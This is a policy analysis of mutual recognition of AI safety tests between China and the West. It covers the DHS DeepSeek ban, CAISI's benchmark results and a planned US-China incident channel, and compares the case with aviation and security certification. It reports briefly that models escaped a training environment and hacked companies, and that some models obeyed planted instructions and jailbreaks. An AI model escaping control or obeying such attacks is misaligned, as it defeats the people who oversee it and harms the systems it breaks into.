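In an order dated 24 July 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems. DHS did not publish the order until October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the text at length, reports that the order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". An American company's software could fall under the ban if it runs on a DeepSeek model. Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

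DHS acted under a 2018 law on government supply chain security. A federal council assesses whether a supplier poses a national security risk and recommends a response. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that DHS then decides for civilian agencies, while the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence decide for theirs. Because the law focuses on the supplier, a good safety test result would be at most one piece of evidence in the supplier's favour.

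Agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception, for example because losing DeepSeek would disrupt essential work. If that period began on 24 July, it ended four weeks before the Federal Register, the government's official journal, published the order.

Most of the reasons DHS gives are about data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives government cyber and intelligence services wide access to companies' systems, so a question typed by an American official could end up with Chinese intelligence. Testing a model's answers can't rule this out. But this concern doesn't apply to every product under the ban, because a company can download DeepSeek's weights and run them on an American server without sending anything to China.

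Another of DHS's reasons, that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", does apply to downloaded models. This concern overlaps with the requirement in China's GB/T 45654 that providers regularly inspect their models for backdoors. An American agency would want to know the results of such an inspection, but it would be unlikely to trust them if they came from the company it suspected.

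China's foreign ministry accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised to protect Chinese companies.

### Restrictions elsewhere

American states acted before DHS. By 11 February 2025, three weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Texas, New York and Virginia had banned the company's AI from government devices. Virginia's order also covers contractors who use state equipment and anyone on a state wireless network, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices that month, and South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it on their computers.

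European authorities have mostly relied on privacy law. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025. That June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it sent German users' data to China without adequate protection. Neither decision depended on how the model answered questions. The EU's AI Act covers the models themselves. It gives Chinese developers of advanced models the same duties as American ones, and having filed with the CAC does not reduce those duties. The first list of signatories to the Code of Practice, in August 2025, included no Chinese companies.

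Some American politicians want to go further than the DHS order. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They found that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor had adopted such models because they are cheap, perform well and can be adapted. The chairmen worry that companies would need years to replace them. They recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open models instead. Congress would have to turn these recommendations into law.

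American cloud companies meanwhile sell access to the same developers' models. Tao (2026) points out in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that Microsoft offers DeepSeek's R1 and that Amazon added Z.AI's GLM-5.3 in October 2026. Selling a model does not amount to recognizing a Chinese assessment of it. When Microsoft added R1 in January 2025, it told customers it had run its own safety evaluations.

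### American tests of Chinese models

The US government also tests Chinese models itself. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 required the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing centre, to evaluate Chinese frontier models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. CAISI published its results for DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

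CAISI used 19 public and private benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4). Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, CAISI could run the models on its own servers without asking DeepSeek for access or relying on any Chinese report.

The best American model did better than the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks. The table lists CAISI's main safety and political results next to the closest part of the Chinese assessment.

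| What CAISI tested | Result | Closest Chinese test |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an agent obeys malicious instructions that someone plants in its task | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to obey than agents using American frontier models | None of the 31 risks covers this |
| Whether a model answers harmful requests after a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round its safety training | R1-0528 answered 94%, the American models 8% | Questions to refuse, with a 95% pass mark |
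| Whether a model repeats Communist Party narratives that CAISI considers inaccurate or misleading | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many | Questions on risks to the state and political system |

DeepSeek could have honestly passed the Chinese refusal test and still done badly on CAISI's jailbreak test. The Chinese test covers political and discrimination risks and doesn't require jailbreak attempts, while CAISI made overtly malicious requests and tried to jailbreak the model. A Western government that accepted a 95% refusal rate as proof of safety would have been badly misled, even if the reported rate was accurate.

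On the political test, training a model to give Beijing's account of Taiwan improves a developer's chances of filing successfully in China but may worsen its result in Washington. The developer could try to satisfy both governments by making the model answer differently in Chinese and English. CAISI later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. Moonshot may not have intended this difference, which could come from the training data.

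A Chinese official might doubt CAISI's independence much as Americans doubt that of Chinese testers. When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs the centre, used them to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". DeepSeek has since released newer models, so the 2025 figures are a poor guide to its current ones. The method will stay useful for longer, because any government with enough computers can repeat it on the next open model.

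### The network of AI safety institutes

Some governments test models together through a network of AI safety institutes, launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China was not a founding member, and no one has publicly announced that it has joined.

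Membership would let Chinese institutes compare methods with Western ones. In 2025, members tested models in ten languages, including Mandarin, but no institute from mainland China took part. Membership alone would not bring recognition, because members run joint exercises to improve their methods and have not promised to accept each other's results. Even Britain and the United States have no such agreement for frontier models.

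### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

The US and Chinese governments have made more progress on warning each other about accidents. Officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but regular talks did not follow. Trump and Xi raised the idea of an official dialogue again in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks that included AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

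Twelve days earlier, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of secretly using the outputs of American models to train their own, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless.

Trump and Xi nevertheless approved the dialogue and an incident channel at their Washington summit a few days later. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), though some experts valued these smaller steps. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' slightly different descriptions of the result.

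| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two countries agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese statement still uses "AI". The difference probably has no practical effect as long as both sides mean the same technology, but it could matter if an American official later argued that an accident with an ordinary chatbot was not a "super intelligence" incident.

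### Which incidents would count?

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly explained what would trigger a warning, who would answer it or what would happen next. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

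Several incidents from the summer of 2026 can be used to test a definition. In July a swarm of OpenAI's models broke out of its training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Models from Anthropic, Google and Moonshot also acted outside the limits of safety tests, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. The July escape mattered to China even though it hit only American companies, because the same models could have reached a Chinese hospital an hour later, and an early warning would then have been valuable.

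Chinese and American officials could also disagree about which incidents are serious. TC260's emergency guidelines put large-scale misinformation that threatens national security in their highest category. If China used those guidelines for the channel, it might expect a warning when an American model spread a false story about the Communist Party, but American officials would be unlikely to send one. The two sides could avoid this by listing the incidents they both care about, such as an AI system breaking into another country's computers.

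Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that the channel does not require the two countries to trust each other first, because it is based on dangers they share. A warning can be useful before anyone has verified it, since an official who hears that a model has escaped can start looking for it at once. A safety assessment is different, because a government that recognizes one gives up its own test. Past hotlines are still a reason for caution about the channel. When American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

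### Did the November exchange take place?

Public sources do not make clear whether the exchange due in November took place. On 11 November the Russian state news agency Sputnik quoted Bessent as saying that the two countries had launched a dialogue (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026), but he may have meant the September agreement. As of 17 November, the governments had still not announced a date. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the next round as scheduled for that month.

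Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The meeting was not the working-level exchange that the two governments had promised. In the same interview, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that people were using them in cyberattacks. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

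Bessent wanted the November agenda to include checks on advanced systems before release, which is the item most relevant to recognition. China's public summary did not mention these checks. If officials discussed them, they would have to explain which dangers they test for and when a result should delay a release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

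Trump's position makes a larger agreement unlikely for now. In Shenzhen, he rejected global AI regulation and warned that rules could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026). Trump's statement does not rule out recognition of test results, since two countries can recognize each other's tests without global rules. But the US federal government does not require developers to pass any test before releasing a frontier model, so a Chinese result would have no compulsory American test to replace.

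### Britain's talks with China

Britain and China held their first government dialogue on AI on 20 May 2025 in Beijing. *AI Safety in China #21* (2025), from Concordia AI, reports that the delegations were led by the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department and a science and technology director from the British Foreign Office. The Chinese side included the CAC, the regulator that receives companies' safety assessments. The British side included officials from the department responsible for Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models.

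The right people were therefore present to discuss tests, but it is unclear whether they did. The Chinese summary mentions "healthy, safe, and orderly development", help for developing countries and further exchanges. Britain had not published a summary when Concordia AI wrote. A few days before the meeting, China's ambassador in London had said that risk testing and assessments were needed. He also warned that "some in the UK" might overstretch the idea of national security. China's foreign ministry later made the same complaint about the DeepSeek order.

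Concordia AI thought the meeting might have covered frontier safety, given Britain's interest in it, but could not confirm this. Britain may be an easier partner than the United States because it competes less directly with China to build the most advanced models. Nothing published about the meeting suggests that either side offered to accept the other's test results.

### Abiri's proposal

Incident channels start working only after something has gone wrong. Abiri (2026) therefore argues in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, that Washington and Beijing should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent put a similar item on the American agenda.

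Testing before release makes particular sense for open-weight models, because copies that people have already downloaded can't be recalled if a warning comes later. A duty to test before release would also give governments something to recognize, because each government would have a required test and an authority that had to act on the result.

The proposal faces obstacles on both sides. Abiri identifies one in the United States, an idea that has already become policy. If the two governments agreed only that "developers must assess safety before release", China could say that its filing system already complied, so the agreement would also need to name the dangers.

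### How China treats Western models

China recognizes Western assessments no more than Western governments recognize Chinese ones. The Interim Measures do not allow a foreign safety report to replace the Chinese assessment. An American developer that had tested for months whether its model could help someone make biological weapons would still have to show that the model refuses political questions in Chinese as China's rules require. Apple's AI features became available to Chinese users through the Chinese filing procedure.

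Most leading American chatbots have not gone that way. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China and restrict access from there, so Chinese rules only partly explain their absence. Chinese companies can still download an American open-weight model and use it internally without filing.

Chinese authorities have also excluded American technology on security grounds. In May 2023, after a security review, the CAC told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying products from the American memory-chip maker Micron. It published few details of its findings. As with the DeepSeek order, a government judged a foreign supplier too risky for sensitive systems but left other customers free to buy.

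China still welcomes other American companies. Intel, Qualcomm and Microsoft exhibited at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026, and Microsoft China won an award there for Copilot Cowork, an AI tool for office work. Chinese researchers also test American models without waiting for their developers' reports, much as CAISI tests DeepSeek. Concordia AI's monitoring platform gives the GPT and Claude families low risk scores, but a Chinese company would still have to satisfy the CAC before offering either family to the public.

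## Is distrust or a difference in aims the bigger obstacle?

The difference in aims is the bigger obstacle to Western recognition of the assessment that China requires today, because even an honest result would leave out most of what a regulator of frontier AI needs to know. Distrust would probably become the bigger obstacle if China began to require tests for catastrophic risk. Experience in other fields only partly supports this view. China, the United States and the EU accept some of each other's aircraft approvals despite their distrust, but the United States and the EU could not make recognition work for electrical goods even though they are allies.

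### Why Western governments might distrust Chinese assessors

The CAC isn't independent of the Communist Party. Its head since 2018, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Suppose Party leaders were promoting a new model as a national triumph, and the CAC learned that the model could help someone make a nerve agent. A Western official could reasonably doubt that the CAC would tell anyone abroad. The official would also struggle to find out independently, since developers may assess their own services and nobody has to publish the reports.

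China's 2017 National Intelligence Law adds to the doubt, because Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep what they learn of it secret. If a Chinese laboratory discovered that a model could break into the software of foreign power stations, an intelligence agency might prefer to use the discovery rather than share it. The laboratory would have to cooperate, and it couldn't tell its foreign partners why its report omitted the finding. The law also requires intelligence agencies to respect people's rights, but a foreign government cannot check that they do.

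These reasons for distrust apply more to a pass than to a failure. A Chinese tester gains little by falsely reporting that a Chinese model is dangerous, so a Western government could act on a failure even if it would not rely on a pass.

Western regulators also have less reason to distrust Chinese assessments of content than of weapons risks. The CAC wants chatbots to stay within China's political limits and can punish companies whose chatbots don't, so it has good reason to want accurate content tests. Chinese assessments are therefore most believable on content, which matters least to a Western frontier regulator.

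### Why China might distrust Western assessors

In the United States, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models need special attention for their hacking ability. The agency also breaks into foreign computer networks, so it has the same reason as a Chinese intelligence agency to keep useful discoveries secret. American law has long let intelligence agencies secretly compel companies to hand over foreigners' messages.

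Some American testing is closed to Chinese officials. Since April 2024, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency has assessed in a top-secret setting whether Anthropic's models could help spread nuclear weapons. Asia Society suggests that such close cooperation strengthens Beijing's impression that American AI companies are becoming part of the national security state.

CAISI works more openly but is vulnerable to politics. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations while the government carried out the new executive order. A Chinese regulator that relied on those evaluations would have suddenly lost them for reasons unrelated to their quality.

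### Why an honest Chinese result might not help

Suppose China resolved distrust by letting European inspectors into a developer's office. The inspectors draw the test questions at random, watch the model answer them and mark the answers themselves. They find that 94% of the answers are safe under the Chinese standard, as the company reported.

A regulator in Brussels would then know that the chatbot seldom produces content that China forbids, but not whether it could guide a chemist through the hardest steps of making a weapon, because nobody had tested that. More inspectors would only increase confidence in the 94% figure.

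The results on privacy and fair treatment wouldn't help much either, because other Western authorities mostly handle those subjects. A frontier AI regulator could trust every figure in the report and still have to run its own assessment from the beginning.

The phrase "different aims" may exaggerate the disagreement. Chinese officials don't want a biological attack any more than European officials do, and TC260's Framework lists the danger. The difference is in what China makes companies test. China could add tests for weapons without giving up any of its content rules, so the obstacle is probably removable. Until China adds them, the Chinese report will be no more useful to a Western regulator than if the two governments disagreed about the danger itself.

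### What each explanation predicts

Other fields can help to test the two explanations, because distrust and different aims don't always occur together.

| Situation | Prediction if distrust is the main obstacle | Prediction if different aims are the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals who want the same protection | Little recognition until each can inspect the other | Recognition without much difficulty |
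| Allies who want different protection | Recognition without much difficulty | No recognition |
| More inspection | Much more recognition | Little change unless the tests change too |

Whether the obstacle is distrust or a difference in aims, allies who want the same protection should recognize each other's tests. If they don't, something else must be preventing recognition.

### Aviation

The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) all aim to prevent aircraft crashes, so aviation shows the effect of distrust when regulators have the same aims.

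The United States and China signed an aviation safety agreement on 20 October 2005, but signing it did not bring recognition. The agreement, which the FAA published as *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America*, required the two regulators to study each other's standards and systems first. They could accept each other's findings only in areas where they agreed that the systems were "sufficiently equivalent or compatible".

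From 2010 the FAA watched the CAAC certify the ARJ21, a Chinese regional jet. In an interview in the World Economic Forum's *The future of China's first homegrown commercial jet* (2015), a representative of the jet's maker describes this exercise as mainly an examination of the CAAC's ability and methods.

Govindasamy and Miller of Reuters reported in October 2015 that the exercise had ended early that year without the American endorsement China wanted. Their sources described technical and bureaucratic disputes. People close to the manufacturer, Comac, suspected that the FAA was also delaying for political and economic reasons. The FAA replied that it had never intended to certify the ARJ21 through this exercise and that it was still working with the CAAC towards certifying a later version.

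The two regulators finally agreed on detailed procedures in 2017, twelve years after the original agreement. The FAA (2018) attributes this to a joint review of the certification system that took several years. The procedures give a Chinese or American approval one of three treatments in the other country:

- **Acceptance:** the other regulator accepts the approval without an application, for example for a minor design change.
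- **Streamlined validation:** it issues its own approval without a technical review, within 35 working days of receiving complete papers and payment.
- **Technical validation:** it reviews the design itself, most thoroughly when the other country has never submitted that kind of product before.

The FAA's *Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness* (2017) also provides for regular checks. Each regulator reviews the paperwork for a sample of the other's approvals and can add visits if the results are worrying. Each also keeps a list of technical areas where it needs more confidence in the other, which turns general distrust into specific things to check. Either side can end the procedures with 60 days' notice.

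Each regulator even accepts findings by people and organizations to whom the other has delegated some of its work. A foreign regulator can therefore recognize an assessment that a company helped carry out on its own product, as long as it trusts whoever supervises the company.

The EU and China signed a similar agreement in 2019. Its text, *Agreement on Civil Aviation Safety* (Council of the European Union, 2018), does not require either side to accept the other's standards. When Comac wants to sell an airliner in Europe, EASA sets the requirements from its own rules, and the CAAC certifies that the aircraft meets them. EASA then bases its decision as far as practicable on the CAAC's tests and inspections, but it can investigate any remaining concerns.

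Europe relies on the Chinese regulator less than China relies on the European one:

| Approval | European approval in China | Chinese approval in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| New aircraft design | China reviews it but accepts some documents automatically | Europe reviews it |
| Major repair, or major change that doesn't alter the basic design | Automatic acceptance | Europe reviews it |
| Minor change or repair | Automatic acceptance | Automatic acceptance |

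The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion of an agreement* (2018) attributes the imbalance to the "different levels of maturity" of the two regulatory systems. EASA also keeps its own list of acceptable Chinese manufacturers, which the CAAC cannot veto. The Commission wanted this list because EASA's earlier checks in China had led to a number of observations.

The agreement gives outsiders much more access than any AI regulator has offered. The two aviation regulators must let each other assess them regularly and ensure that companies give both of them access. If one side doesn't meet its obligations, the other can stop accepting its certificates after consultations and 30 days' notice. A good record can also lead to lighter reviews, because each regulator decides how closely to review the next design partly from its experience with the other.

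The C919, Comac's rival to the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737, shows how slow this process is for a whole airliner. Comac applied for European approval in 2019, but the pandemic interrupted the work. Fortune (2024) reports that Comac restarted its application in November 2023 and asked EASA to finish by 2026. According to Business Recorder, EASA's director expected in April 2025 that certification would take another three to six years, which would mean 2028 at the earliest.

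EASA's pilots began flying the C919 in Shanghai around the start of 2026, deliberately stalling and spinning it. Chen (2026), in *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet*, reports that they were finishing these flights in July. Two unnamed sources said the pilots had found no major hardware risks but that certification was not imminent. The aircraft had by then been carrying Chinese passengers for three years.

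These flights are not proof of European distrust, since EASA also flew Boeing's 737 MAX itself before letting it return to service in Europe. A demanding regulator may want to test any important new or suspect design, whichever country it comes from.

Aviation is strong evidence that distrust need not prevent recognition altogether. Western regulators accept some CAAC findings without repeating the work, even though the CAAC belongs to the same Party-led state as the CAC. The EU signed its aviation agreement with China two years after China passed the intelligence law. Western regulators accept the most for minor changes, where a mistake would matter least, and they accepted very little until they had spent years examining the CAAC.

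### How far aviation resembles AI

Air crashes are visible and happen often enough worldwide for regulators to learn from them. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China had relied on the FAA's approval of the design, but it grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, two days before the FAA did. Investigators later criticized the FAA for leaving too much of the safety assessment to Boeing. Foreign regulators learned from the crashes that they had trusted an inadequate assessment.

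A government that wrongly accepted a test for biological weapons might not discover its mistake until an attack. It also couldn't withdraw the model if people had already downloaded the weights. Some AI dangers produce smaller accidents that regulators can study, such as the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026. Regulators can learn about hacking and loss of control from those accidents, but little about whether a test for biological weapons works.

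Aircraft also change slowly. Comac can't redesign the C919's wings between the last test flight and the first delivery without the CAAC noticing, but an AI developer can retrain a model in days. Aviation regulators have had decades to agree on how to test a wing, while AI testers are still working out how to measure how much a model can help someone working with a pathogen. Recognition would therefore probably be harder for AI than the aviation example suggests.

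### Computer security

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. A laboratory tests the product, and a national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. About thirty countries, including the United States, Germany, Japan and India, accept each other's certificates under a recognition arrangement.

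Member countries accept only fairly basic levels of testing from each other, unless they have jointly written the requirements for that kind of product. They periodically send experts to examine each other's certification bodies. A country that wants to issue certificates must first let these experts follow its work on real products.

China adopted the same standard in 2001 as GB/T 18336 but has stayed outside the arrangement. It is unclear whether the members would refuse to admit China or China would rather not join, though both are plausible. Western researchers have linked China's main security testing centre to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and the centre might not welcome foreign examiners. China has also insisted on its own tests for security products its government buys, and foreign companies have feared that these tests would expose their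 source code.

Although both sides use the same standard, each government wants its own computers to be secure and may want to break into the other's. An intelligence service that learns of a flaw in a popular router can report it or exploit it, so a certificate from a laboratory close to that service would worry any foreign buyer. The distrust in this field comes partly from a real conflict of interest, so the case doesn't cleanly separate distrust from a difference in aims. It does show that copying a standard word for word isn't enough to secure recognition.

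Huawei's experience suggests that trustworthy assessors aren't always enough either. Spain's certification body, a member of the arrangement, has certified the Chinese company's 5G base stations, yet the United States and several of its allies restrict Huawei equipment. A certificate covers one version of a product, which the manufacturer can later change with an update, so trust in the assessor does little to reassure a government that distrusts the manufacturer.

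Tests of an AI system's hacking ability would face the same difficulty, because governments may want to use the abilities that the tests reveal. The conflict is much weaker for tests of loss of control, since neither government gains from an AI system that nobody can shut down.

### Electrical goods

The United States and the EU signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998. NIST's *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) lists the agreement's six sectors, including telecommunications equipment, medicines and electrical safety. The text of the *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement* explicitly does not require either side to accept the other's standards.

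The electrical part of the agreement never worked, even though the two governments were close allies and both wanted to protect people from shocks and fires. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, insisted on assessing each European laboratory itself, while European officials expected it to accept the laboratories that their own governments had chosen. The EU eventually suspended this part. Manufacturers seem to have lost little, because they could go back to the earlier rules, as one member pointed out in *MRA US-EU*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list.

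The two governments also disagreed about what counts as proof of safety. European manufacturers can declare many of their electrical products safe, and officials check them after they go on sale. OSHA requires independent laboratories to test such products before American workers use them. The European Commission called this requirement a trade barrier and asked OSHA to accept manufacturers' declarations. OSHA invited comments on the idea in *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2008) and rejected it two years later. OSHA's head called the existing system reliable and cost-effective, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA decides against using EU’s electrical safety system*.

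Neither distrust between governments nor different aims explains this failure well, because the same two governments succeeded in other parts of the same agreement. The German electrical manufacturers' association ZVEI (2023) confirms that recognition covers radio equipment and electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other). The part on medicines went unused for almost two decades, until the American drug regulator assessed the inspectors of each EU country and began to rely on them.

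The attitude of OSHA, the agency in charge, seems to have mattered more than relations between the US and the EU. OSHA's job is to protect workers, and it had little to gain from making trade easier. European manufacturers continue to seek an agreement. Orgalim (2023) proposed a new one for machinery and electrical equipment, noting that OSHA still requires independent testing for 37 categories of product.

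OSHA won't accept a German manufacturer's own assurance that its kettle is safe, so an American agency could reject a Chinese developer's report on its own chatbot without any special distrust of China. But California relies heavily on developers' own assessments under SB 53, so it would need a better reason to reject a Chinese report than that the developer wrote it.

### Trusted inspectors with different aims

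Governments can trust each other's inspectors but want different protections. Malaysia, for example, can fully believe an American certificate that a shipment of beef is free of disease. But American food inspectors don't check whether meat is halal (meets Islamic requirements), so the certificate doesn't show that, and better disease inspections wouldn't either.

Malaysia approves foreign halal certifiers, including some in the United States, to check meat against the religious rules. American law doesn't need to include those rules for an American certifier to know them and apply them honestly. Chinese laboratories could likewise run Western tests for catastrophic risk while China kept its own content rules, if Western governments trusted the laboratories.

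### Commercial and strategic rivalry

A government might trust a foreign result and want the same protection but still refuse to recognize the result because doing so would help a competitor. If rivalry were the main obstacle, governments would be strictest with the products that threaten their own companies most.

Aviation provides some support for this. The FAA certified the Y-12, a small Chinese turboprop, in the 1990s, while neither the FAA nor EASA has approved the C919, which threatens Boeing and Airbus. But a large airliner is also harder to assess, and a crash can kill far more people, so caution would produce the same pattern. The European Commission said it expected its agreement with China to save European companies time and money, but it also gave Comac a route into the European market.

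Rivalry is more intense in AI, and it makes distrust worse. Asia Society describes how Chinese researchers argue, correctly, that a serious safety assessment requires access to the model, while officials in Washington can see the request as an attempt to obtain American technology. The US government has also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of China's leading research institutes, on a trade blacklist. That would make it an awkward partner for joint tests even if its work were excellent.

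Rivalry explains less about the EU, which treats Chinese and American developers of advanced models alike. It also can't explain why Britain and the United States, which cooperate closely on AI testing, don't formally recognize each other's results for frontier models.

### Agencies without enough expertise or power

The lack of recognition between Britain and the United States suggests a more basic obstacle than distrust or different aims. Asia Society identifies an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing. The bodies that know how to test frontier models can't block a release, and the bodies with more power lack the expertise. In the United States, CAISI can test a model but can't stop its developer from releasing it. In China, CnAISDA's members can run the tests, but the more powerful CAC lacks the specialists to judge catastrophic risk.

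Under the EU–China aviation agreement, one side relies on the other's regulator only if that regulator has legal power over companies, clear responsibilities, enough qualified staff, written procedures, proper records and a regular inspection programme. CAISI lacks the legal power and the CAC lacks the qualified staff, so neither could meet equivalent requirements for frontier AI even if the two governments fully trusted each other. The EU's AI Office comes closer, since it can demand evidence from developers and fine them, but it is new to the work.

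Weak agencies would delay recognition even after leaders had agreed to it. A Chinese tester might send an American agency a reliable warning about a model, and the agency would have no power to act on it. Asia Society considers this weakness a more immediate constraint than mistrust, though it accepts that mistrust and competition remain fundamental.

However, weak agencies partly reflect what each government aims to do, since governments can hire experts and change laws. China built an effective system for controlling what chatbots say within a few years because its leaders wanted one. It hasn't yet built one for catastrophic risk, and the White House has ruled out compulsory licences for frontier models.

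### How far the cases tell the explanations apart

The cases provide more evidence about distrust than about different aims. In aviation, distrust made recognition slower and narrower but didn't prevent it, and audits gradually increased recognition. In computer security, Western countries still don't recognize Chinese certificates, probably because each side has reason to fear what the other would do with a security flaw. China and the West are rivals in both fields, and none of the cases lets us separate the effects of rivalry from those of distrust.

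There is less evidence about the effect of different aims. Aviation and electrical safety involve governments that want much the same protection, so they can't show what happens when governments want different things. The halal example can, but it only illustrates the logical point that an accurate answer to one question doesn't answer another. That point is sound, but it can't show how far Western regulators would recognize Chinese assessments if China did test for what they want to know.

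The difference in aims seems to be the bigger obstacle at present. If Western inspectors could verify every Chinese filing report tomorrow, frontier regulators would still learn almost nothing about weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control. If China instead began to require good tests for those dangers, regulators might not believe the results, but they could ask for audits, as aviation regulators did, or repeat the tests on models with open weights.

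If China required such tests and let foreign laboratories repeat them, distrust of Chinese assessors and different aims would be poor reasons for Western governments to refuse even to consider the results. If they still refused, rivalry or the weakness of their own agencies would be a more likely explanation.

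## Could a catastrophic-risk core be separated from the content rules?

A catastrophic-risk core could probably be separated from the content rules. A Chinese laboratory could test a model for catastrophic risk and leave the content rules out of its report. Chinese law allows such a report, and political training probably wouldn't spoil most of the tests. It would be harder to find a Chinese body that foreigners would believe and that could also act on a bad result.

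Leading Chinese and Western researchers have already asked for something similar through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin founded IDAIS, which had met five times since October 2023, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The Venice meeting produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which doesn't bind any government. Its signatories accepted that countries' safety frameworks might differ, but wanted states to work towards "mutual recognition and commensurability" so that officials could compare results across countries.

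### Legal separation from the filing

A CAC filing covers a service offered to the Chinese public. A catastrophic-risk test can cover the underlying model, so it can have its own report, date and signatures. The filing rules don't forbid companies from commissioning such a test, and Shanghai AI Lab already publishes frontier tests outside the filing system. A developer could give a foreign regulator the catastrophic-risk report without sharing its test questions about subversion.

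A separate report would also avoid some of the secrecy around filing. The duty of secrecy in the Interim Measures would not clearly apply to a test done under a private contract, though the National Intelligence Law still would. A short Chinese rule allowing named laboratories to share catastrophic-risk results abroad would remove much of this doubt.

A Western government could start without a treaty. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer already has to assess the danger from weapons and loss of control. A Chinese developer could attach a Chinese laboratory's report to its own evidence, and the AI Office could decide how much weight to give it. This would be partial recognition only if the office accepted the report in place of a test it would otherwise have wanted.

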